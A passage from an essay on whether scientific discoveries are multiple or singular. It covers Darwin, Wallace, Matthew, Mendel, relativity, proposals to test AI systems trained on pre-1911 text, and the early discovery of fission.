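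Recent comparisons confirm that the measures disagree. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) compared novelty scores with experts' labels for papers and found that a text-based measure matched the experts' judgements better than Uzzi and colleagues' score did. *The double-edged sword of recombination* used the text of patents to identify those that started new topics. These patents came more often from searches within familiar areas of technology, while broad recombination was associated with economic value. If distant combinations were the main source of new ideas, one would expect the opposite, although a new topic in a patent's text need not be a breakthrough.

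Studies usually measure a paper's success by its citations, which don't measure truth or importance. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* notes that citations vary between fields and depend on social habits. An eight-year citation window would also count a paper as a failure if nobody saw its value for thirty years, even though discoveries of that kind are the most likely to be delayed if their discoverer gives up. A better test of accessibility would be to calculate Shi and Evans's surprise scores for discoveries that different people made independently, such as Bikard's paired papers, and compare them with the scores of similar papers that have no known twin. If the repeated discoveries were much less surprising, a high score would be some evidence that a discovery would have come much later without its discoverer.

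### Research that uses AI

Ding and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to 1.1 million papers from 2004 to 2024, of which about 700,000 used AI methods. After allowing for field, year and features such as the number of authors, papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of sources, but only 5.0 points more likely to introduce a new phrase. The gap between these increases was widest when scientists applied an existing AI model as a tool, with 19.1 points for unusual combinations and 2.3 for new phrases. When they adapted a model to their own problem, the increases were 12.0 and 10.2 points.

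This looks like evidence that AI mainly helps people recombine what they know, but part of the effect may come from citing the AI methods themselves. A biologist who uses a neural network will usually cite both computer science and biology, an unusual pairing whether or not the biology is new. Scientists who take up AI may also have been more adventurous to begin with.

A paper can draw on unusual sources and still address the same problem as many others. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They used a language model to place the papers in a 768-dimensional space, with similar topics close together, and measured how widely random batches of papers were spread. The spread was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that did not. It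 was smaller in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields, even though scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not.

The difference in breadth is modest, and most of these papers used earlier kinds of machine learning, with people choosing the questions. But the likely cause, the availability of data, may persist. Hao and colleagues found that it explained much of the concentration, while a topic's popularity and funding explained almost none. If automated research also goes where data are plentiful, it will make repeated discovery more common in those areas and do little to shorten the wait for ideas elsewhere.

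## Natural selection and the laws of heredity

The British naturalists Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out the theory of natural selection, and enough of their drafts and letters survive to compare how they did it. A few years later Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, now in the Czech Republic, published the basic laws of heredity. Biologists made almost no use of them until 1900, when three botanists reported the same results.

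### The ingredients of natural selection

Natural selection follows from a few premises. Animals and plants produce more young than can survive. The young differ slightly from one another and tend to inherit their parents' traits. Those whose traits suit their surroundings survive and breed more often, so the population changes over many generations.

The first premise came from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that human populations tend to outgrow their food. Darwin and Wallace both illustrated this with calculations about birds. In their *Three Papers on the Tendency of Species to form Varieties* (1858), Darwin imagined eight pairs of birds, of which only half breed each year, with each breeding pair rearing four young. If none die, the number doubles every year, and 16 birds become 16 × 2⁷ = 2,048 after seven years. Wallace, in *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely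 From the Original Type*, calculated that a single pair could increase to nearly ten million in fifteen years. Bird populations do not grow like this, so huge numbers must die each year, and small differences between birds may affect which ones survive.

*Wallace's and Darwin's natural selection theories* (Ginnobili and Blanco, 2017) describes much else that the two men had in common. Both had sailed overseas as naturalists and thought about how species were distributed across islands and continents. Both had read Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology* on their travels and knew the work of Edward Blyth, which anticipated parts of the theory. Each found the mechanism soon after accepting that species change, Darwin between 1837 and 1838 and Wallace between 1855 and 1858.

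Darwin and Wallace used the example of breeding in opposite ways, however. Darwin knew that breeders had transformed cattle and sheep within a few years by choosing which animals to mate, and he argued that nature could do the same over a thousand generations. Wallace was answering opponents of evolution, who pointed out that domestic varieties tend to revert to the original form when people leave them alone. He replied that domestic animals were a poor guide to wild ones, and that poodles and short-legged sheep could never have arisen in nature.

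Malthus was not essential either. The Scottish geologist James Hutton described selection among dogs in 1794, four years before Malthus's essay. According to the Wallace Fund, Hutton reasoned that where dogs lived by speed and sight, the slowest would be most likely to die, and that where scent mattered more, the race would become good scent hounds. People therefore reached the central idea from several different sets of ingredients.

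### The events of 1858

Darwin had the theory in outline by the end of 1838. He wrote a sketch in 1842 and a longer essay in 1844 but published neither. The botanist Joseph Hooker read the essay in 1847. Wallace was collecting specimens in the East Indies when he remembered Malthus in February 1858. He wrote out his idea on the island of Ternate and sent it to Darwin, asking him to pass it on to Lyell.

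On 18 June 1858, Darwin wrote to Charles Lyell that the resemblance between Wallace's essay and his own 1842 sketch was the most striking coincidence he had ever seen, and that Wallace could not have written a better summary of the sketch. He expected his originality to be "smashed", but thought his planned book would keep its value because "all the labour consists in the application of the theory". On 1 July the Linnean Society, a natural history society in London, heard Wallace's essay and extracts from Darwin's unpublished writings. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

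Darwin had set out the core of the theory in his essay of 1844, so he cannot have taken it from Wallace. Some writers still suspect that he borrowed details, but Smith (2016) notes that they have no solid evidence. Darwin's influence on Wallace is harder to rule out. Ginnobili and Blanco think the similarities in wording are too close to be chance, and suggest that historians look again at the two men's contacts before 1858. Darwin wrote in a second letter to Lyell, on 25 June 1858, that he did not believe Wallace had got his views from anything in his correspondence with Darwin, and none of the surviving letters from that correspondence discusses natural selection. Some of the similar wording may come from shared reading, since Darwin credited Lyell and others with excellent writing on the "struggle for life".

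Darwin's silence also gives some evidence of how long an unpublished idea can remain undiscovered. He explained the theory to only a few people, and about nineteen years passed before Wallace reached it. If other naturalists together had a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, a wait that long would happen about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent if the chance were 2.5 per cent a year. One case can't settle the rate, but this one fits the lower figure better. There were many naturalists, but most believed that species were fixed and so had no reason to look for a mechanism of change.

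### Whether they found the same theory

Bowler (1976), in *Alfred Russel Wallace's Concepts of Variation*, argues that Darwin and Wallace had different theories, although the introduction to their joint papers, quoted in CDU eBooks' *Darwin and Wallace papers*, credits both men with "the very same ingenious theory". Darwin explained how selection among individuals creates new varieties. In one of his examples, the slightly faster members of a species of wild dog catch more hares and leave more young, until the whole breed is faster. Wallace's essay mentions the struggle between individuals but soon moves on to competition between existing varieties, and does not explain where they came from.

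Wallace imagined a variety of antelope with shorter legs, which predators would reduce in number. Bowler points out that Darwin's process would not have produced such a variety, because selection would have removed short-legged individuals before they could establish one. Wallace may have understood this in 1858 without saying so. He described selection among individuals clearly in 1864, but by then he had read Darwin's book, so we can't know whether he would have reached the idea on his own.

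Ginnobili and Blanco find that Darwin's and Wallace's versions of natural selection share the idea that a useful trait makes an organism more successful at some activity, and that the organism therefore leaves more offspring. In Wallace's essay the activity is always survival, but by 1844 Darwin had also included competing for mates and spreading seeds further on the wind. They therefore treat Wallace's theory as a special case of Darwin's, and they think Darwin's version owed its later success to the range of facts it could explain.

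Darwin told Wallace that the theory was "just as much yours as mine", while Wallace in old age called Darwin its "sole and undisputed discoverer". Wallace's essay is good evidence that the core of the theory could be worked out by 1858, but much weaker evidence that anyone else would soon have worked out the rest or gathered Darwin's supporting facts.

### Patrick Matthew and other forerunners

If describing the core idea counts as discovery, natural selection had more than two discoverers. The physician William Charles Wells described it in 1818, and the Scottish fruit grower Patrick Matthew did so in 1831, in a book about growing timber for warships. *Patrick Matthew* (2022) counts 29 sentences on natural selection in the book's 28-page appendix.

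Matthew reprinted long extracts in *Nature's law of selection* (1860), a letter to the *Gardeners' Chronicle* in which he claimed priority over Darwin. In them he wrote that nature produces far more offspring than it has room for, and that only the individuals best suited to their circumstances survive to reproduce. He also complained that foresters had filled their plantations with weak pines by gathering seed from small, early-maturing trees, because it was easy to collect.

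Darwin told Lyell that Matthew's account was "a complete but not developed anticipation", in a letter quoted by The Victorian Web, and he later wrote that the differences between his view and Matthew's were unimportant. Derry and Dagg (2020), in *The Origin of Specious*, think the differences were large. Matthew believed that catastrophes repeatedly destroyed most living things and that the survivors then branched into new species while they had few competitors. Dagg and Derry (2022) describe selection in his scheme as "a force of conformity", which kept each species uniform.

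| | Matthew, 1831 | Darwin, before 1859 | Wallace, 1858 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main competitors | Individuals | Individuals | Established varieties |
| When one species splits into several | After catastrophes, with little competition | During competition within the species | During competition between species or varieties |
| Use of breeding | Compared with selection in nature | Main analogy | Rejected as a guide to nature |

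In the extracts, Matthew wrote that selection acts on small differences among offspring and that a breed changes in character when its circumstances change, which narrows the gap somewhat. He therefore identified selection as a cause of adaptation, but not as the cause of branching. Whether he counts as an independent discoverer depends on which of these ideas is considered the discovery.

The appendix had almost no effect. In his April 1860 reply to the *Gardeners' Chronicle*, Darwin apologised for not knowing about it and suggested that his ignorance would surprise no one, given how brief the appendix was and where it had appeared. In his second letter, *The Origin of Species* (1860), Matthew blamed the times instead. He wrote that a professor had told him he had read the book but dared not teach its views. Matthew is the only source for this story, but if it is true, at least one naturalist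 had seen the idea and kept quiet.

Matthew added that natural selection "did not appear a discovery" to him, because it seemed self-evident. He had therefore given readers little reason to accept it, let alone to reorganise biology around it. In one Wallace Fund article, his version is "a short dead twig on the tree of human knowledge". The criminologist Mike Sutton has accused Darwin and Wallace of taking the idea from Matthew, but in a separate article the Wallace Fund finds no documents to support the charge. It adds that one could build an equally speculative case against Matthew, since one of his lecturers at Edinburgh strongly supported Hutton.

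### Mendel's peas

Darwin had no satisfactory account of how offspring inherit variations. Mendel's experiments supplied one. He crossed pea varieties with clear-cut differences, such as round or wrinkled seeds, and counted the offspring. The first generation all resembled one parent, but the other parent's trait reappeared in about a quarter of the second.

In modern terms, each plant has two hereditary factors for a trait and passes on one of them at random. Call the factor for round seeds A and the factor for wrinkled seeds a. A cross between two Aa hybrids gives AA, Aa, aA and aa with equal probability. Because A is dominant, only aa has wrinkled seeds, so the expected ratio of round to wrinkled is three to one. For two traits inherited independently, the expected share of offspring with both recessive traits is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

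Mendel's materials were ordinary. Gardeners had long crossed plants, and *100 years of the theory of the gene* points out that Darwin described something much like dominance in *On the Origin of Species*. But Mendel planned his experiments and evaluated the results in an unusual way, according to *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*.

Mendel presented his work in 1865 and published it in 1866. Several publications mentioned it over the next 34 years, but *Johann Gregor Mendel* reports that nobody grasped its main point. The paper's limited circulation probably contributed, as did Mendel's promotion to abbot two years after publication, after which he did not continue the research. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* gives both explanations, along with the much-disputed suggestion that Darwin's theory had absorbed everyone's attention.

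Carl Nägeli, a botanist in Munich and the leading authority on natural hybrids, knew Mendel's pea results but did not see their importance, which poor circulation can't explain. *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics* calls him the person best placed to see their relevance. Mendel wrote to him for seven years and sent him seeds and instructions, but Nägeli never repeated the experiments. According to *The power of stories in Pediatrics and Genetics*, he seemed to have forgotten Mendel entirely when he published his own theory of heredity in 1884. Most biologists recognised the importance of the results only afterwards.

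### The rediscovery of 1900

The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries, the German Carl Correns and the Austrian Erich von Tschermak published results like Mendel's in 1900. By then biologists had more reason to care about such results. August Weismann had argued that only germ cells, such as eggs and sperm, carry inheritance, and that changes to the rest of the body do not affect them. *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* describes a bitter dispute in the 1890s over whether evolution proceeds gradually or by sudden jumps. De Vries favoured jumps, and evidence that traits pass unblended from parent to offspring bore directly on the question. *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* dates the link between heredity and chromosomes, the structures that carry genes, to 1902–1903, too late to have prompted the rediscovery.

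De Vries, Correns and Tschermak all insisted that they had read Mendel only after doing their own experiments. *Johann Gregor Mendel* questions whether de Vries was candid about his debt. De Vries published first and mentioned Mendel in a footnote, though *From natural theology to the extended synthesis* says he failed to credit Mendel at first. Correns readily acknowledged Mendel's priority, but he had been Nägeli's student, and the *Bicentennial* article says he came across Mendel's paper as early as 1896. Tschermak's claim is even more controversial, and some accounts count only de Vries and Correns as rediscoverers.

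The three botanists did their own experiments, but it is less certain that each reached the explanation without Mendel's help. Correns might have seen Mendel's paper in 1896 and missed its point, as Nägeli had. Historians also disagree about how much of the explanation the paper contained. The *Bicentennial* article credits the three botanists with formulating the laws and argues that the letters in Mendel's notation stood for visible characters, while others credit Mendel with inferring paired hereditary factors.

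The timing suggests that Mendel's laws became much easier to discover shortly before 1900. If rediscoveries had come at a steady rate of one every 34 years, a second would have followed within a year of the first only about 3 per cent of the time. Alternatively, the rediscoverers may have drawn on Mendel's paper, or on one another, more than they admitted.

How much difference Mendel made also depends on whether de Vries and Correns worked out the laws of heredity without his paper. If they did, genetics would have begun at about the same time without him, even though he published 34 years before them. If they needed his paper to make sense of their results, genetics began earlier because of him, by an unknown amount.

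Orosz and Vértessy (2021) point out in *What's in a name?* that rediscovery is common in biology. Emilio Veratti observed a network of membranes inside muscle cells in 1902, and biologists found it again with electron microscopes in the 1960s. Orosz and Vértessy think such topics re-emerge because they are so important. But we know about neglected discoveries only if someone makes them again or finds the original, and that may happen too late to matter. Hutton's account of natural selection, for example, went largely unnoticed until 2003.

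## Relativity and other supposed singletons

Albert Einstein's two theories of relativity are the usual examples of discoveries that needed one exceptional person. The special theory, from 1905, describes how measurements of space and time differ between observers who move at constant speed relative to one another. The general theory, from 1915, covers gravity. The special theory is the weaker example because other physicists already had most of its equations.

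### Special relativity

Nineteenth-century physicists thought of light as a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. If Earth moves through the ether at 30 kilometres a second, light should take slightly different times to travel along Earth's path and across it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths, recombined them and found no such difference. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, many physicists kept the ether and assumed that something hid its effects. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shorten in the direction they move through it. To explain the result, Earth's diameter would have to shorten by only about 6 centimetres.

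By 1904 Lorentz had equations that convert one observer's measurements into those of another moving at speed *v*, where *c* is the speed of light:

*x*′ = (*x* − *vt*) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Lorentz regarded *t*′ as a mathematical aid, but in 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained that moving observers who set their clocks by exchanging light signals would arrive at Lorentz's "local time", at least approximately. In 1904 he stated the principle that the laws of physics are the same for observers at rest and in uniform motion. In June 1905, a few weeks before Einstein submitted his paper, Poincaré corrected a flaw in Lorentz's work and showed that two of Lorentz's conversions in a row amount to a single conversion of the same kind.

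Einstein assumed only that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion and that light in a vacuum has the same speed for all of them. From this he derived the equations that Lorentz had built up piece by piece to fit experiments. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, stresses that the meaning of *t*′ changed. Poincaré and others had considered it fictitious, but for Einstein it was simply time. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the square root in the equations is 0.8, so a moving clock advances 80 seconds while the clocks it passes advance 100. Lorentz's equations give the same figure, but on Einstein's account no observer's time is the true one, and the ether is unnecessary.

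Lorentz and Poincaré never fully gave up the ether, even after reading Einstein. The physicist Wilhelm Wien proposed that Lorentz and Einstein share the 1912 Nobel Prize, which neither won. He credited Lorentz with finding relativity's mathematical content and Einstein with reducing it to a simple principle.

Special relativity was a multiple discovery if we count the equations and their predictions, but Einstein was alone in 1905 if we count the new idea of time. Late in life he judged that the theory had been ripe for discovery that year, while his biographer Walter Isaacson thinks anyone else would have needed at least ten more years. The two estimates may refer to different parts of the theory, since physicists could have kept using Lorentz's equations successfully for years while still believing in the ether.

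### General relativity

In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. But physicists had almost no experimental reason to replace Newton's theory. Zahavy counts a single known anomaly, in the orbit of Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts 43 arcseconds (just over a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had suspected that an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, caused the extra shift.

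Einstein started instead from the well-known fact that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate if nothing else acts on them. This happens because the mass that gravity pulls on equals the mass that resists acceleration. Newton had confirmed this equality to one part in a thousand, and by Einstein's time Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to about one in a billion. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. His equivalence principle holds that no experiment inside a small closed room can show whether the room is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space.

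The principle has consequences that nobody had observed. If a room accelerates upwards, light that enters through one wall will hit the opposite wall slightly lower, so gravity must bend light too. In a room three metres wide on Earth, the drop is about half a millionth of a billionth of a metre, less than the width of a proton.

Einstein came to see gravity as curvature in space and time, with falling objects following the straightest available paths. He lacked the mathematics for this, and in 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann directed him to work that Bernhard Riemann had begun in the 1850s. Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had turned that work into a practical system by 1901. In its components, general relativity was therefore a recombination of a known fact about falling, special relativity and an existing geometry, but hardly anyone else had a reason to combine them.

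The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a rival theory of gravity in 1912 and 1913. It was simpler than Einstein's, made gravity compatible with special relativity and predicted that everything falls at the same rate. Einstein took it seriously, and in 1914 he and Adriaan Fokker showed that it too could be written in terms of curved space and time. But it predicted that gravity would not bend light and that Mercury's orbit would shift slightly in the wrong direction. Nordström's work suggests that without Einstein, physicists would still have looked for a new theory of gravity, but might have settled on a different one.

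The mathematician David Hilbert came closer to the final result. He heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and the two exchanged letters that November. Hilbert presented his version on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations. Printer's proofs show that Hilbert revised his paper before it appeared in 1916, and historians disagree about whether he had the equations before he saw Einstein's. Either way, he began with Einstein's central idea that the geometry of space and time is the gravitational field. Hilbert would probably have finished the theory within months if Einstein had stopped work in October 1915, but that is little evidence of what would have happened if Einstein had stopped in 1906.

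Estimates for that longer delay are mostly guesses. In one online discussion, a contributor recalled a physicist saying that the theory would not have appeared until the 1970s, and later called the figure dubious. The argument was that a simpler theory, "linearised gravity", explains most of the relevant observations without any idea of curvature. It does give the right bending of starlight, but it gets Mercury wrong by a third:

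| Theory | Extra shift of Mercury's orbit, arcseconds per century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge, arcseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nordström's theory | −7 | 0 |
| Linearised gravity | +57 | 1.75 |
| General relativity | +43 | 1.75 |

Astronomers in 1915 already knew Mercury's orbit well enough to reject the first two. Particle physics offered another route. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli wrote equations for the kind of particle that would carry gravity. By the early 1960s Richard Feynman and others had shown that if gravity also acts on its own energy, as it must, those equations lead to Einstein's. They already knew Einstein's equations, which made the derivation much easier. A delay of a few decades is therefore plausible, but nobody has a good way to narrow it down.

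### Lists of discoveries ahead of their time

In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked readers of an online forum which scientific advances would have taken much longer without their discoverers. John Wentworth, another AI researcher, asked a similar question in 2024. He reasoned that multiples are useful for studying the predictable part of history, but people who want their own research to matter should learn from discoveries nobody else was close to making. His examples included special relativity, and he recalled that Lorentz and Poincaré had the mathematics twenty years before Einstein. The gap was five years at most, since Joseph Larmor published equivalent equations in 1900 and Lorentz did so in 1904.

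Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory was another of Wentworth's examples, and a better one. He thought the closest earlier work was about twenty years old and lacked the core ideas. But at around the same time as Shannon, several engineers, including Jacques Laplume in France and William Tuller in the United States, independently found similar formulas for how much information a noisy line can carry. As with special relativity, though, only one person had the theory that explained the formula. Shannon alone proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below the limit the formula gives.

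A reader suggested Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microbes in the 1670s with microscopes he made himself. He kept his best methods secret, and it took decades for other people's instruments to match his. But Robert Hooke saw the microbes in 1677, about a year after Leeuwenhoek reported them, so secrecy did little to stop a skilled rival who knew what to look for.

Another candidate was the spherical Earth. Greek philosophers had the idea by the fourth century BC, but as far as surviving records show, Chinese scholars did not reach it independently, and it gained influence in China only after Jesuit missionaries brought it around 1600. Some readers objected that any sailor can see a distant island's peak before its beach, but the same would be true on a domed Earth, and Chinese astronomers had two thousand years to draw the conclusion. The case is unusually strong because the two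 communities had so little contact that Greek success could not have discouraged Chinese scholars from looking.

One reader collected other candidates from two AI systems and removed those already known to be multiples, but other readers then found rivals for some of the rest. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, but James Dewar was also studying how metals conduct electricity near absolute zero. In 1964, when two radio astronomers at Bell Labs accidentally detected the faint radiation left over from the early universe, a group at Princeton was already building equipment to look for it.

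Ngo's criterion of a long delay can also be weak evidence of rare insight. In 1899 Frank Morley noticed that if you divide each angle of a triangle into three equal parts, the dividing lines nearest each side meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Geometers had missed this for two thousand years, and without Morley it might have stayed unknown much longer. But the likely reason is that nobody was looking, and the result had few consequences.

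Showing that a discovery was a singleton is hard because the best evidence comes from discoveries that had little influence. If a result is ignored for decades, as Mendel's was, historians can see how long other people took to reach it. If everyone accepts it at once, historians can't make that comparison, and the quick acceptance may itself mean that the field was ready. A lost result that experts recognised as a major advance when it resurfaced would be better evidence. General relativity provides no such evidence, because every later physicist could read Einstein's work.

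### The 1911 test

An AI system could in principle supply the missing comparison. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposes giving a system only what people knew before a great discovery and asking it to reproduce the discovery. In a version published in May 2026, experts would choose the discovery without telling the system's developers, and a team would supply the results of any experiment that was possible at the time.

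Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as proof of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

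The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By the end of that year Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence principle and a prediction that the Sun bends starlight. A system given all of these would still need to find the geometry and the equations, which took Einstein four more years. But it would already have the equivalence principle, which Hilbert also took from Einstein. A cutoff in 1906 would test whether a system could find that principle itself.

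Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that today's language models would fail because they lack a way to invent explanations. He says they are good at finding patterns in large datasets and increasingly good at proving what follows from given assumptions. But general relativity required new assumptions when almost no data pointed to them, and Einstein found them by imagining physical situations such as falling. The history supports the point about data. The conclusion that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a step is much less secure, because it rests on one historical case and no experiment. Einstein also had constraints to guide him, since any new theory had to agree with Newton's for weak gravity and slow motion, and a machine can search under constraints too.

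### Language models trained on old text

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to ignore the last century does not reliably remove knowledge from that period, especially when it bears only indirectly on the question. Several teams have therefore run the test with models trained from scratch on old text.

The only reported attempt to rediscover relativity this way is by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, in a project called Machina Mirabilis. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it clues to quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity, according to the newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026). The clues included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to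 the idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, producing plausible physics of the period without connecting the facts.

Even the partial success has a caveat, because Hla's standard model was trained on some text from after 1900, as he discloses in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, on which he built his physics reasoning models, was further trained on physics texts from before 1905. The years between 1900 and 1905 include Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in fixed amounts, which was Einstein's starting point for light quanta, and Lorentz's equations. Hla also trained another series of models only on pre-1900 text, which he filtered for anachronisms.

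Larger models have similar problems. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English published before 1931. They filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but information about the Second World War and the division of Germany still got into the model. They raise Hassabis's question but report no test of it, and their cutoff would be too late for one because it comes fifteen years after general relativity.

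Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with their model, TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from 54 billion tokens of text. When they trained it to follow instructions, they allowed only answers whose words came from a pre-1913 source passage or a short list of common words. A modern AI model still wrote some of the questions.

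To check a cutoff, developers often measure a model's surprise at descriptions of later events. If a model assigns a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰ to a 50-byte description, its surprise is 60/50 = 1.2 bits per byte. Luo and colleagues found that surprise rises after the cutoff in historical models but stays fairly flat in a modern one. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, reports a similar rise in a model whose training data included the history used for the check. A rise in surprise may partly reflect how much text about each period was in the training data, and it cannot rule out a few leaked pages, even one of which could invalidate a relativity test.

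The historical models are also far too weak for their failures to mean much. Luo and colleagues gave several models a set of difficult school science questions, mostly with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent:

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
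| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Some questions assume modern knowledge, which puts the older models at a disadvantage. Even so, a model that does no better than chance at school science was unlikely to find relativity, whether or not the discovery needed rare insight. Talkie and TypewriterLM were also trained mainly on English, while Einstein and Riemann published in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita's main account of their geometry was in French. A fair test would need a much more capable model that was also trained on texts in the main European scientific languages.

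### Hindsight in the question

Removing later physics from a model's training data does not help if the prompt contains the answer. The lift experiment that Hla gave his model illustrates the equivalence principle, so it supplied the step that best supports the claim that Einstein's insight was rare. The choice of facts is also a hint, since the photoelectric effect was one puzzle among many in 1900 and a prompt that singles it out reveals which puzzle will matter. The published version of *The Einstein Test* warns against such guidance, but suggests asking a system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed that effect before 1905, and recognising it as real was much of Einstein's contribution.

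Rewording the question may not stop a model from recalling the answer either. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms of their fields, to see whether modern models can work out the solutions instead of recalling them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how well such disguises work on an easier task. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two competing explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87 per cent of the time when the historical episodes had their real names and 48 per cent when they were disguised, with chance at 50 per cent. For relativity it stayed at 100 per cent, because the expression √(1 − *v*²/*c*²) is recognisable even with different letters. Without the relativity trials, the disguised score falls to about 35 per cent, so the model had apparently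 been recognising the episodes rather than judging the explanations.

Hindsight can also affect which answer people choose. Suppose one answer in a thousand happens to resemble light quanta. In 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. Physicists in 1900 would have had no reason to pick out that answer, though a physicist today would spot it at once. A convincing test would require the system to choose its best answer and defend it before anyone compared it with Einstein's.

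The meaning of a pass under those conditions would depend on the system's ability. If the system were no better at physics than an ordinary researcher of 1911, a pass would suggest that the discovery was accessible and that Einstein's contemporaries had mostly not been looking for it. If it were far better than any human physicist, a pass would show that machines can now supply such insight, but it would be weak evidence of how rare the insight was in 1911. A failure by a strong, well-read system would support Zahavy's view, especially if the same system could complete the theory once given the equivalence principle.

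*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative, since no text about those laws exists to leak. Zhang describes an experiment of this kind by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues, who gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but never found the law of gravity. Instead, it came up with a different, wrong law for each system.

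## Nuclear fission and the attempt to keep it quiet

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two large pieces. Its discoverers had plenty of data to work from, whereas Einstein had almost none to point him towards general relativity. Physicists had been producing fission in their laboratories since 1934, but nobody recognised it until December 1938. Other laboratories confirmed it within weeks, and a few physicists tried to keep the next results from Nazi Germany.

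### Four years of misread experiments

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, at one element after another. A nucleus that absorbs a neutron often turns into the next heavier element. Uranium was the heaviest element known, so Fermi hoped to make heavier ones from it. He expected one or two new radioactive substances but found at least four, and by 1937 Lise Meitner, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had counted at least nine. Nearly everyone thought most of them were elements heavier than uranium.

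In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that Fermi had not ruled out the possibility that the nucleus was breaking into several large pieces. According to Pearson (2015), Fermi knew of the suggestion but did not act on it, perhaps because Noddack had earlier claimed, mistakenly, to have discovered a new element. Fermi also wrapped his uranium in foil to block its natural radiation, and the foil stopped the fission fragments too. Other groups apparently saw the fragments' electrical pulses but attributed them to their electronics. When Strassmann thought he had found barium in 1936, Meitner told him to throw the result away, since a barium atom is only a little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom. In July 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić in Paris found lanthanum, barium's neighbour in the periodic table, but assumed it had to be something heavier.

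All of them believed that a neutron could knock nothing larger than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus. Nobody had seen an exception, and theory seemed to rule one out. The standard calculation put an even split of uranium at 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely as the release of an alpha particle. But the calculation assumed that the neutron strikes one small cluster in the nucleus and leaves the rest undisturbed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued in 1936 that the whole nucleus shares the neutron's energy, but he did not see that this made fission possible.

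Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, points out that the chemists were also wrong about how elements beyond uranium would behave, so the fragments looked like the elements they expected. In reply, Pearson doubts that a correct periodic table would have changed Fermi's mind, because the surprising number of substances was already a warning.

### Six weeks from Berlin to California

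Letters between the physicists allowed Stuewer (1985), in *Bringing the news of fission to America*, to date most of what followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 December 1938 | Hahn writes to Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, that one product of the uranium behaves like barium |
| 22 December | Hahn and Strassmann submit their paper |
| Late December | Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch work out an explanation |
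| 3 January 1939 | Frisch tells Bohr in Copenhagen |
| 6 January | Hahn and Strassmann's paper appears |
| 13 January | Frisch detects the fragments |
| 16 January | Bohr lands in New York, and the news reaches Princeton |
| 25 January | A team at Columbia University detects the fragments |
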